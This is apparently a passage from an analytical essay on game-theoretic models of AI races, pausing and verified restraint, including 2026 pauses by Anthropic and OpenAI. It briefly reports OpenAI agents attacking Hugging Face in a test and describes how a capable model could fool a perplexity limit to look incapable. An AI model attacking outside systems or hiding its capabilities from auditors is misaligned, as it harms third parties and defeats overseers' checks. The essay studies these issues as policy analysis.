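That exception depends on every team weighing risks the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many projects, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found some support among human players for the prediction that weaker teams take more risks.

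The finding about information is harder to turn into advice. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, an effect their game leaves out. Sarah Kreps goes further in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. She argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Her concern is war through miscalculation, whereas Armstrong and colleagues model careless engineering, so openness could reduce the first danger and increase the second. In the same collection, Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

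Armstrong and colleagues also assume that, at full enmity, a team values a disaster and a rival's success equally, at 0. Extinction would presumably be worse than losing a race, and Roussel and colleagues find their Trust and Subversion regions partly because their model allows for this.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A simpler game shows what separates the two. Suppose that if nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone gets 1 if all goes well, but there is a probability q of a catastrophe worth −C. Building alone is worthwhile only if (1 − q) × 1 exceeds qC, which means

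q < 1/(1 + C).

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, building alone is worthwhile at any risk of catastrophe up to 50%. The limit falls to 10% if the catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the limit, neither side wants to build while the other holds back, so the game is a trust dilemma. The harm from losing to a rival affects how much each side must trust the other, but it doesn't affect the limit, because nobody can lose to a rival who isn't building.

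The limit equals the risk cutoff in the build-or-never models, 1 − U₀/U_AI, because a country gains U_AI − U₀ by winning and loses U₀ in a catastrophe. So a country is tempted to build alone exactly when it would want to build with no rivals. Someone who thinks the technology is too dangerous to build even without competitors therefore can't also describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

The discount rate therefore helps determine which game two countries are playing. In Jones's model with γ = 2 and 10% growth, a government that discounts at 2% a year would accept a 3% risk of extinction to build AI while its rival held back, but one that discounts at 0.5% would not. If AI also lengthened lives, a lower discount rate could instead make building more attractive.

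The best reply on behalf of the race argument is that the people who decide may put a very high value on winning. On Bostrom's assumption of 1,400-year lives, someone who cares only about their own life expectancy would build alone at almost any risk. Leaders who think the danger is tiny would also be tempted, whatever experts believe.

But a low risk creates a prisoner's dilemma only if both sides would also rather nobody built than race each other. Suppose that C is 9, each side has an even chance of winning, and the loser ends up no worse off than if nobody had built. Below a risk of about 5%, both sides expect to gain from the race, so there is no dilemma. Between 5% and 10%, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10%, a trust dilemma. If losing is instead as bad as winning is good, they face a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 10%. The race argument therefore requires that the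 risk be low enough for each side to want to build, and that a rival's victory would do real harm.

The answer may also differ from one kind of AI to another. Beall (2025), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, distinguished the competition with China for commercial and military advantage from a race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against "time and our own creation". Ordinary AI products carry little risk of extinction, so two countries may have good reason both to compete over them and to hold back from superintelligence. But the chips, data centres and research that produce ordinary AI products also bring superintelligence closer.

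#### Danger that comes with the prize

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the premises of the race argument imply that the race is a trust dilemma. If superintelligence gives its owner complete military superiority, rivals have reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same superiority over their fellow citizens, which might end democracy in the country that won the race.

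In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative game, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They infer that verification doesn't have to be perfect. On these numbers, each side should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that the other will.

This low figure depends on the assumption that falling behind is only slightly worse than racing together. If a side that holds back alone gets −10 instead of 0, holding back makes sense only if it is at least 58% confident that its rival will do the same. If it gets −50, the threshold rises to 86%. People who fear permanent domination by a hostile state would choose a number like −50, so they can accept that the game is a trust dilemma and still think racing is sensible.

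Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States could build superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which the United States regards as just as bad as losing control itself. A country concerned with its own survival would then build, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. They respond that racing also risks war and the loss of democracy. If those risks raised the total danger of building to 30%, the United States would do better to hold back, even with a 20% chance that China went ahead.

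#### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and lower two of its payoffs. They first lower the payoff when both sides race, because a race leaves less time for safety research, legislation and diplomacy. Then they lower the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

| | Supporters' view | After adding the dangers | After doubting the advantage |
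|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change makes the race worse for everyone but leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact. The second removes the gain from racing against a rival that holds back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But in the last column, racing still gives the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and a higher one if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race. Holding back can be the better choice only if the payoff for racing alone falls below 3. If it fell to 2, a country would hold back once it was at least 50% confident that its rival would too.

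Threats might bring it down that far. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. A country that raced alone would then expect to lose its data centres before it could win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but warn that it could lead to war, especially if data centres became so secure that only missiles could disable them. They prefer agreements on safety rules with penalties for violations, which would also make racing alone less attractive.

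Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic, because a country that races may persuade its rival to do the same. This is a fair objection to the fourth premise, that rivals will go ahead whatever we do. These games don't capture it, because both sides choose at the same moment and neither can influence the other.

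### How well the premises hold up

The winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a small lead may not be enough, and that a large one would be hard to keep. Rivals can steal the leader's model, train their own on its answers, or sabotage the leader's computers. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, so a nuclear power could still deter an invasion. Lawfare adds that the race has no finish line comparable to landing on the Moon.

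Supporters of racing can answer that AI may soon speed up its own development, so that a lead of a few months turns into an enormous gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control, in which case nobody would hold the advantage. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, notes that a state may attack or race because it fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is possible.

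The premise that China will race regardless is also uncertain. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in one year. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models and wide adoption than in reaching AGI first. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* draws a similar conclusion from China's apparent willingness to stay a year or two behind in AI while it builds robots and drones.

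If that is right, the race would be mainly among American companies, which the US government can regulate. But some Chinese companies talk about building AGI, and a country that isn't racing now could start if its rival stopped before building it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claimed in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Less than a year later, Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers.

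An agreement to hold back would require each side to check on the other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems look alike and run throughout the economy, so inspectors could confirm compliance only by seeing secrets that no state wants to reveal. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor, because it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They concede that monitoring would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many small sites or to use far less computing power.

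Detection matters most if a country can respond to what it finds, which a single-decision game does not allow. Abraham and colleagues therefore also analyze their game over many rounds, and Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch their rivals and react.

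## Races played over time: when rivals can hold back together

A race to AGI lasts for years, so a country that sees its rival speed up can speed up too. That threat can make holding back worthwhile even when the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if played only once. But this works only if rivals learn of each other's progress in time to respond and care enough about what happens later.

### Answering a rival that speeds up

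Abraham and colleagues extend their game over many rounds. In each round, play continues with probability p. Otherwise AGI arrives and the game ends with the same payoffs as before. In the earlier example, racing alone raised a country's expected prize by 12, and racing by either country lowered both countries' payoffs by c. Between rounds, the countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Each earns C if both hold back and D if both race, and a country that races alone earns F.

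Suppose first that each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. Against a careful rival, holding back is then better if

(12 − c) × (1 − p)/p < C − F.

The first bracket is the net gain from racing alone when AGI arrives, and the fraction spreads that gain over the rounds of waiting. If c is 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 0.22. A country would hold back only if that earned it at least 0.22 more per round than racing. This is unlikely, because a faster developer usually has better products to sell. If c is 15, the left side is −0.33, and a country would hold back as long as racing alone earned less than 0.33 extra per round.

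Much more restraint is possible when countries can respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger", both hold back until one of them races, and then both race until AGI arrives. If interim returns are the same at every pace, neither country gains by racing first as long as

c > 12 × (1 − p).

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, c only has to exceed 1.2, compared with 12 in the single-decision game. A country that cheats improves its odds only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If AGI arrives later, the two countries have even odds again, but the AGI is a dangerous one instead of a careful one.

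A round is the time a rival needs to notice and respond. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within that time, c has to exceed 6. Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that countries will cooperate only if they can verify each other's commitments, because they can't punish violations they don't detect.

They don't discount from one round to the next, but impatience has the same effect as slow detection. If a payoff one round later counts for a fraction b of its value, c has to exceed 12 × (1 − pb). With yearly rounds and a 10% chance of arrival, this threshold is about 1.7 for a government that discounts at 5% a year and 3.9 for one that discounts at 25%.

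Interim returns can reverse these results. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is possible when C is larger than D and AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round. But if faster development brings better medicines and software along the way, D may be larger. Suppose C is 2, D is 3 and F is 4. At a 10% chance of arrival per round, c then has to exceed 11.1 for cooperation to be possible. At 1% it has to exceed 100, because the countries would give up the extra returns for longer.

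A known end date is also a problem. If both countries know in which round AGI will arrive, and c is below 12, each will race in that round whatever happened before. Neither then has any later cooperation to lose by racing in the round before, so both race in that round too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the chance of arrival is the same in every round. If AGI became visibly imminent, an agreement to hold back could break down when it was most needed.

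### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, rather than in rounds, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard λ of a disaster that permanently ends all profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate β for each unit of its rival's.

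Suppose that racing adds one unit of capability a year, α is 10%, β is 6%, and g is 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow by α − β, or 4% a year. If both move along the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 2% a year and nobody is in danger. With a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate r, the two paths are worth

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)), racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)),

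measured in years of current profit. Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β),

which is 2% a year in the example. The discount rate is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels.

This condition shows which path the firms would choose together. Fudenberg and Koh then look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and safety and neither firm can gain by changing its plan. They find two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 2% and 5% here. The table uses a discount rate of 5%.

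| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 years of profit | 33 | racing only |
| 3% | 25 | 33 | racing or pacing |
| 6% | 14 | 33 | pacing only |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less profit by slowing down with its rival than by slowing down alone. A leader that slows to the speed of safety research gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets back (1 − g)β, because the rival takes less of its business. Between the cutoffs, each firm will therefore pace if the other paces and race if the other races. Above 5%, a leader at the threshold would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

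In this model, two firms tied at the threshold can sustain pacing whenever both would earn more by pacing than by racing, so no hazard creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm sees the other's speed immediately, so one that accelerates gains no lead before its rival can respond.

Between the cutoffs, the firms still have to trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both answers fit a trust dilemma, though a chief executive risks very little by saying this in public.

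The 2% cutoff is also far from a safe level of risk. It is the point at which danger starts to outweigh profit growth for the firms, which ignore everyone else's losses. At a hazard of 1.5% a year, both firms would rather race, and the chance of disaster within 50 years would be 53%. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted some of the harm to society.

Whether the firms hold back also depends on where they start. If both are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and they are in danger while they wait. At a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 5%, they would pause for up to about 6.4 years, but would race if safety research needed longer. Firms that delay a pause too long may therefore lose their reason to agree to one.

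### How patience affects restraint

The discount rate cancels only if the hazard is constant. If the hazard grows as capabilities move further beyond the threshold, it is highest late in a race, and patient firms give that period more weight than impatient firms do. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the rising hazard with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

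Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points for each year of racing. The effective hazard is 2.2% for a pair of firms that discount at 5% a year, 1.5% for a pair at 8%, and 1.2% for a pair at 10%. With a cutoff of 2%, only the pair that discounts at 5% can sustain pacing. The other two pairs face the same technology but race because they care less about the later years.

In this respect firms behave like Jones's planner when growth is the only benefit. But investors usually discount the future at much higher rates than philosophers defend for human welfare, so a planner could want restraint when the firms do not, even if both agreed about the danger.

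Patience can also help firms cooperate in taking risks. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if r + λ is below α and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, the firms have an equilibrium in which both earn more than they would by pacing. In it, the firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, and each accepts the danger of the other's turn in exchange for a turn of its own. The example meets these conditions at a 3% hazard and a 5% discount rate, since r + λ is 8% and α is 10%, but not at an 8% discount rate, which raises r + λ to 11%.

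### Safer technology and faster safety research

Faster safety research makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs drop from 2% and 5% to 0.8% and 2%. At a hazard of 3%, firms could sustain either racing or pacing before the rise, but can sustain only pacing after it.

Making the race less dangerous has the opposite effect. If engineers halve the hazard from 3% to 1.5% and g stays at 0.5, firms that might have kept to a safe pace will race instead. The effect of safety work therefore depends on whether it allows faster progress without danger or only reduces the danger of going too fast.

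*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) describes a similar problem between states. In each period, two states choose whether to deploy a risky technology or wait and learn more about it. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster for both.

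In one of the paper's examples, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state is ahead. If the powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states deploy it immediately. Above 17% the laggard can hold off, and above about 20% the leader can too. An improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Below 17%, further improvements make the race safer, since both states are already deploying the most powerful version they have.

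How the laggard behaves depends on hostility between the states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A capable and very hostile one uses it while still behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore reduce the risk when the states are very hostile but increase it when they are less so.

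### What rivals can see

AI companies can keep new models secret for a while. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a model becomes visible to the rival, and affects profits and danger, only after a fixed deployment lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to hold back can then build a lead before its rival finds out.

With the same growth rates, a 5% discount rate and a constant hazard of 3%, the firms can sustain pacing if the lag is no more than about 12 years. The limit falls to 2.2 years at a hazard of 2.2%, and to 1.1 years at 2.1%. Secrecy therefore does most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. If every rate were ten times as high, which may be closer to the speed of the AI business, the limits would be a tenth as long. Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing even with complete openness, while above the upper cutoff they can sustain it at any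 lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator in each company, such as METR, which tests AI models, could shorten the lag. Their model probably understates the value of this because it treats undeployed models as harmless, whereas the METR report they cite is about risks from AI agents that companies use internally.

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is too long, racing until disaster becomes self-sustaining, even though both firms would rather stop. In the paper's simplest case, that happens when the average delay exceeds

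(λ − α + β)/(rα).

With α at 10%, β at 6% and a hazard of 12%, the limit is 16 years at a discount rate of 5% and 4 years at 20%. Impatient firms need faster detection because the reward for stopping first comes only after the rival notices and stops too.

Faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival may never be willing to stop. In their example, a year of racing has a 63% chance of ending in disaster, so even a little trust is valuable. Suppose a firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms can both stop on an agreed date. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, each prefers to race until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will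 soon follow.

Openness about capabilities, as opposed to behaviour, also has mixed effects. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. Inspections designed only to check whether a country is keeping to an agreed pace would avoid some of this danger, but inspectors could hardly check the pace without learning something about capabilities.

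### How long a verified pause can last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two countries could sustain a mutual pause if they had to pay for inspections. He has in mind proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Meanwhile, both would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited facilities.

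Most of Gan's starting figures for the race come from the same group. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely, because about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so the later the follower secretly resumed development, the less time it would need to catch up. That time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though nobody has cheated in the meantime and the visible gap is unchanged.

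The catch-up time gives the leader a chance to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both hold back, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds, and 1 if both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 32% chance of catching it in time, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5. With 12 months to catch it, inspections this good lower each country's payoff by 0.86, well below the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The loss grows as the available time shrinks, and reaches 1.5 when 6.9 months are left, which is 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, both countries would rather race than accept that loss.

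| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |
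| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Growing computing power made a pause more useful in Gan's model of a single company, but in this model of rivals it makes a pause harder to sustain. An agreement that also froze the number of chips, which inspectors would be counting anyway, would stop that growth.

Deterring a country from cheating takes less inspection than catching it. With just enough inspection to deter cheating, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching one within 12 months would need about three and a half times as much inspection as either country is willing to buy. Gan also counts only the money spent on inspections and leaves out the harm from military secrets that inspectors might see, which may be greater.

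Gan says that no evidence guides his figures for how much governments value survival and control, and the inspection cost is also illustrative, so the date of 18.9 months is not a forecast. He also assumes that a follower gains something important by overtaking a paused leader. In his calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. The follower therefore has a reason to cheat if even a brief lead could decide a war, but not if only finishing first matters.

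Mutual restraint reduces the danger in Gan's simulations. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if both pause for 12 months and 7% if both pause for 24. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it also finishes, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79%, compared with 99% if they race.

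### Threats that are too dangerous to carry out

The grim trigger and Gan's agreement both depend on a threat to resume the race. If racing is dangerous enough, a country that catches its rival cheating may do better to keep waiting, and the threat won't deter a rival who knows this.

Gan's main example avoids this problem by using milder risks than his simulations produce. With the simulated risks, the leader would not restart during the first six months of the pause, so no amount of inspection could deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4, but the countries would need some other way to cover the first six months.

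A country could threaten to sabotage its rival's project instead of racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. In the model, powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike increase instability. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

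His result on repetition seems to contradict that of Abraham and colleagues, who find that repeated play can make cooperation possible. But repetition helps only if a country that has been cheated can still retaliate. If a breakthrough might disarm it, waiting to see what the rival does is dangerous, and striking first becomes more attractive.

Rewards are an alternative to threats. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Even without outside enforcement, both sides can prefer to keep this pact. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them. For AI, the leader would also need discoveries it could share without helping the laggard build the forbidden systems.

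### More rivals, changing governments and different beliefs

All these models have two players. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their result for firms that immediately see each other stop also holds for more than two firms, since each firm that stops can expect the rest to follow. Trusting every rival gets harder as their number grows. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 66% with four rivals and 39% with nine. A small developer may also be harder to detect than a superpower.

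The models treat each country or firm as one decision-maker with fixed aims. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' research, but companies may lobby against an agreement or hide work from their own government. Elections can also make leaders impatient. A leader who expects a 25% chance of losing office each year, and cares only about what happens while in office, discounts the future about as heavily as the 25% government in the repeated game. A treaty can outlast the leader who signed it, but a successor may think the danger is exaggerated and withdraw.

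Rivals may also disagree about the danger from the start. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and acknowledge that different perceptions would change the countries' choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 3% a year and the other believes it is 1%. The second firm expects to earn more by racing for ever than by pacing for ever, so the two cannot sustain permanent pacing, however worried the first firm is. Better evidence would make an agreement possible only if it raised the second firm's estimate above 2%.

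## What one developer's pause changes

A developer can pause even if its rivals won't agree to join it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among American AI developers that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". That claim is about the developer's own interests, and it holds in the game by Roussel and colleagues unless a catastrophe would be very bad compared with losing. The stronger claim that a lone pause would make no difference to anyone depends partly on arithmetic.

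### How far a pause moves the frontier

The frontier is the most capable AI that anyone has. Suppose that the leading developer is a time L ahead of its closest rival and stops completely for a time P. The frontier then stands still until the leader resumes or the rival catches up. A rival that learns nothing from the leader catches up after L. If a share h of the rival's progress depends on new work by the leader, the rival slows down too and needs L/(1 − h). After resuming, the leader may also recover a fraction x of the lost time, because its computing power kept growing. The delay to the frontier is

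D = the smaller of (1 − x)P and L/(1 − h).

If a developer with a six-month (26-week) lead pauses for six weeks and recovers none of the lost time, a dangerous level of capability arrives six weeks later. What the rival learns from the leader affects only the remaining lead, which is 20 weeks if the rival learns nothing and 23 weeks if half of its progress depends on the leader. Learning matters more in a long pause. A one-year pause would delay the frontier by six months in the first case and by a full year in the second, which matches the catch-up time in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*.

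If the two developers are level, L is zero, so a pause by one of them does not delay the frontier. A pause by a developer that is behind does not delay it either. In both cases, the claim that stopping alone is futile is correct as far as the frontier is concerned.

Growing computing power can undo most of the delay from a short pause, for example if reaching the dangerous level takes a fixed amount of computing and the leader's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it pauses.

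| When the leader would have reached the dangerous level | Delay from a six-week stop |
|---|---|
| In 6 months | 22 days |
| In 1 year | 11 days |
| In 2 years | 3 days |

In two years the developer has 16 times as much computing power, so three days of work then make up for six weeks lost today. Progress also needs ideas and experiments that take calendar time, so the developer would probably recover less than six weeks' progress in those three days.

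### The pauses of 2026

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought that spending even an extra year or two on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

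Altman, Musk and the head of Google DeepMind backed the call on the day it appeared, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a model delays progress at the frontier only if it also slows the research behind the next model.

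On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files a thief would need. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

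In the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI development, starting one pretraining run six weeks late while research and development continue delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the simulation slightly understates the delay. A short delay is to be expected, because researchers keep finding better methods while the run waits, and the run can use them when it starts in January. The estimate is of little use for predicting what would happen if a developer stopped all its research, which Anthropic has not done.

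Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. If Anthropic kept this promise throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

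Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposed, optimistically, that six more generations of Anthropic's models remained, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks if all progress stopped each time. Gould and Bostock estimate a shorter delay because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants as a legal minimum would fall well short of his extra year or two.

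A week of delay now covers more progress than it used to. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. At that pace, six weeks bring as much improvement on this measure as ten months did before.

### How rivals responded

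OpenAI has matched some of Anthropic's openness. In his reply to the September essay, copied in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the Frontier*, Altman promised outside evaluators with the same kind of access. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer released Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that he was "responding in kind".

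This is some evidence against the premise that rivals carry on regardless. Anthropic's example may not have caused the change, because OpenAI had its own reasons for alarm after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Altman said his company had already been discussing pacing for weeks. If a rival delayed a training run because Anthropic had done so, that would be much stronger evidence than an exchange of graphs, but it is too soon after the November announcement to expect such a delay.

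The exchange could still help make a conditional promise ("we will stop here if you do") credible. Pachocki proposed common limits that no developer would cross until its ability to monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, the measure of prediction error that OpenAI published. To enforce the limits, the companies would have to measure perplexity the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes a naive comparison misleading.

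Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a third party could solve this problem with a shared set of test texts. They worry more about cheating. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, so it would appear incapable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They still favour the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve.

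### Signals, safety work and law

A pause may also persuade a rival that the developer is serious about pausing. In the game by Roussel and colleagues, if a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good, a state should pause once it is 48% sure that its rival will. A pause that raised a rival's confidence from 40% to 50% would therefore make pausing the rival's best choice, even if the pause itself delayed nothing. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

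A signal is credible only if a developer that intended to race would lose a lot by sending it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished a pretraining run and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could determine whether the pause was real, so the September commitment is a more useful signal than the delay alone.

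A pause also gives the developer time for safety work, which can help whether or not rivals respond. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that at each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the next generation won't destroy humanity, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Six weeks spent on security before a training run can protect that model from theft, even if this delays the frontier by only a few days. Nobody has measured how much the transfer of 100 people reduces the risk, and it does little about rivals' models unless the rivals adopt what Anthropic learns.

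Amodei believes that AI companies often follow a competitor's example on safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. The evidence is his own account of his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

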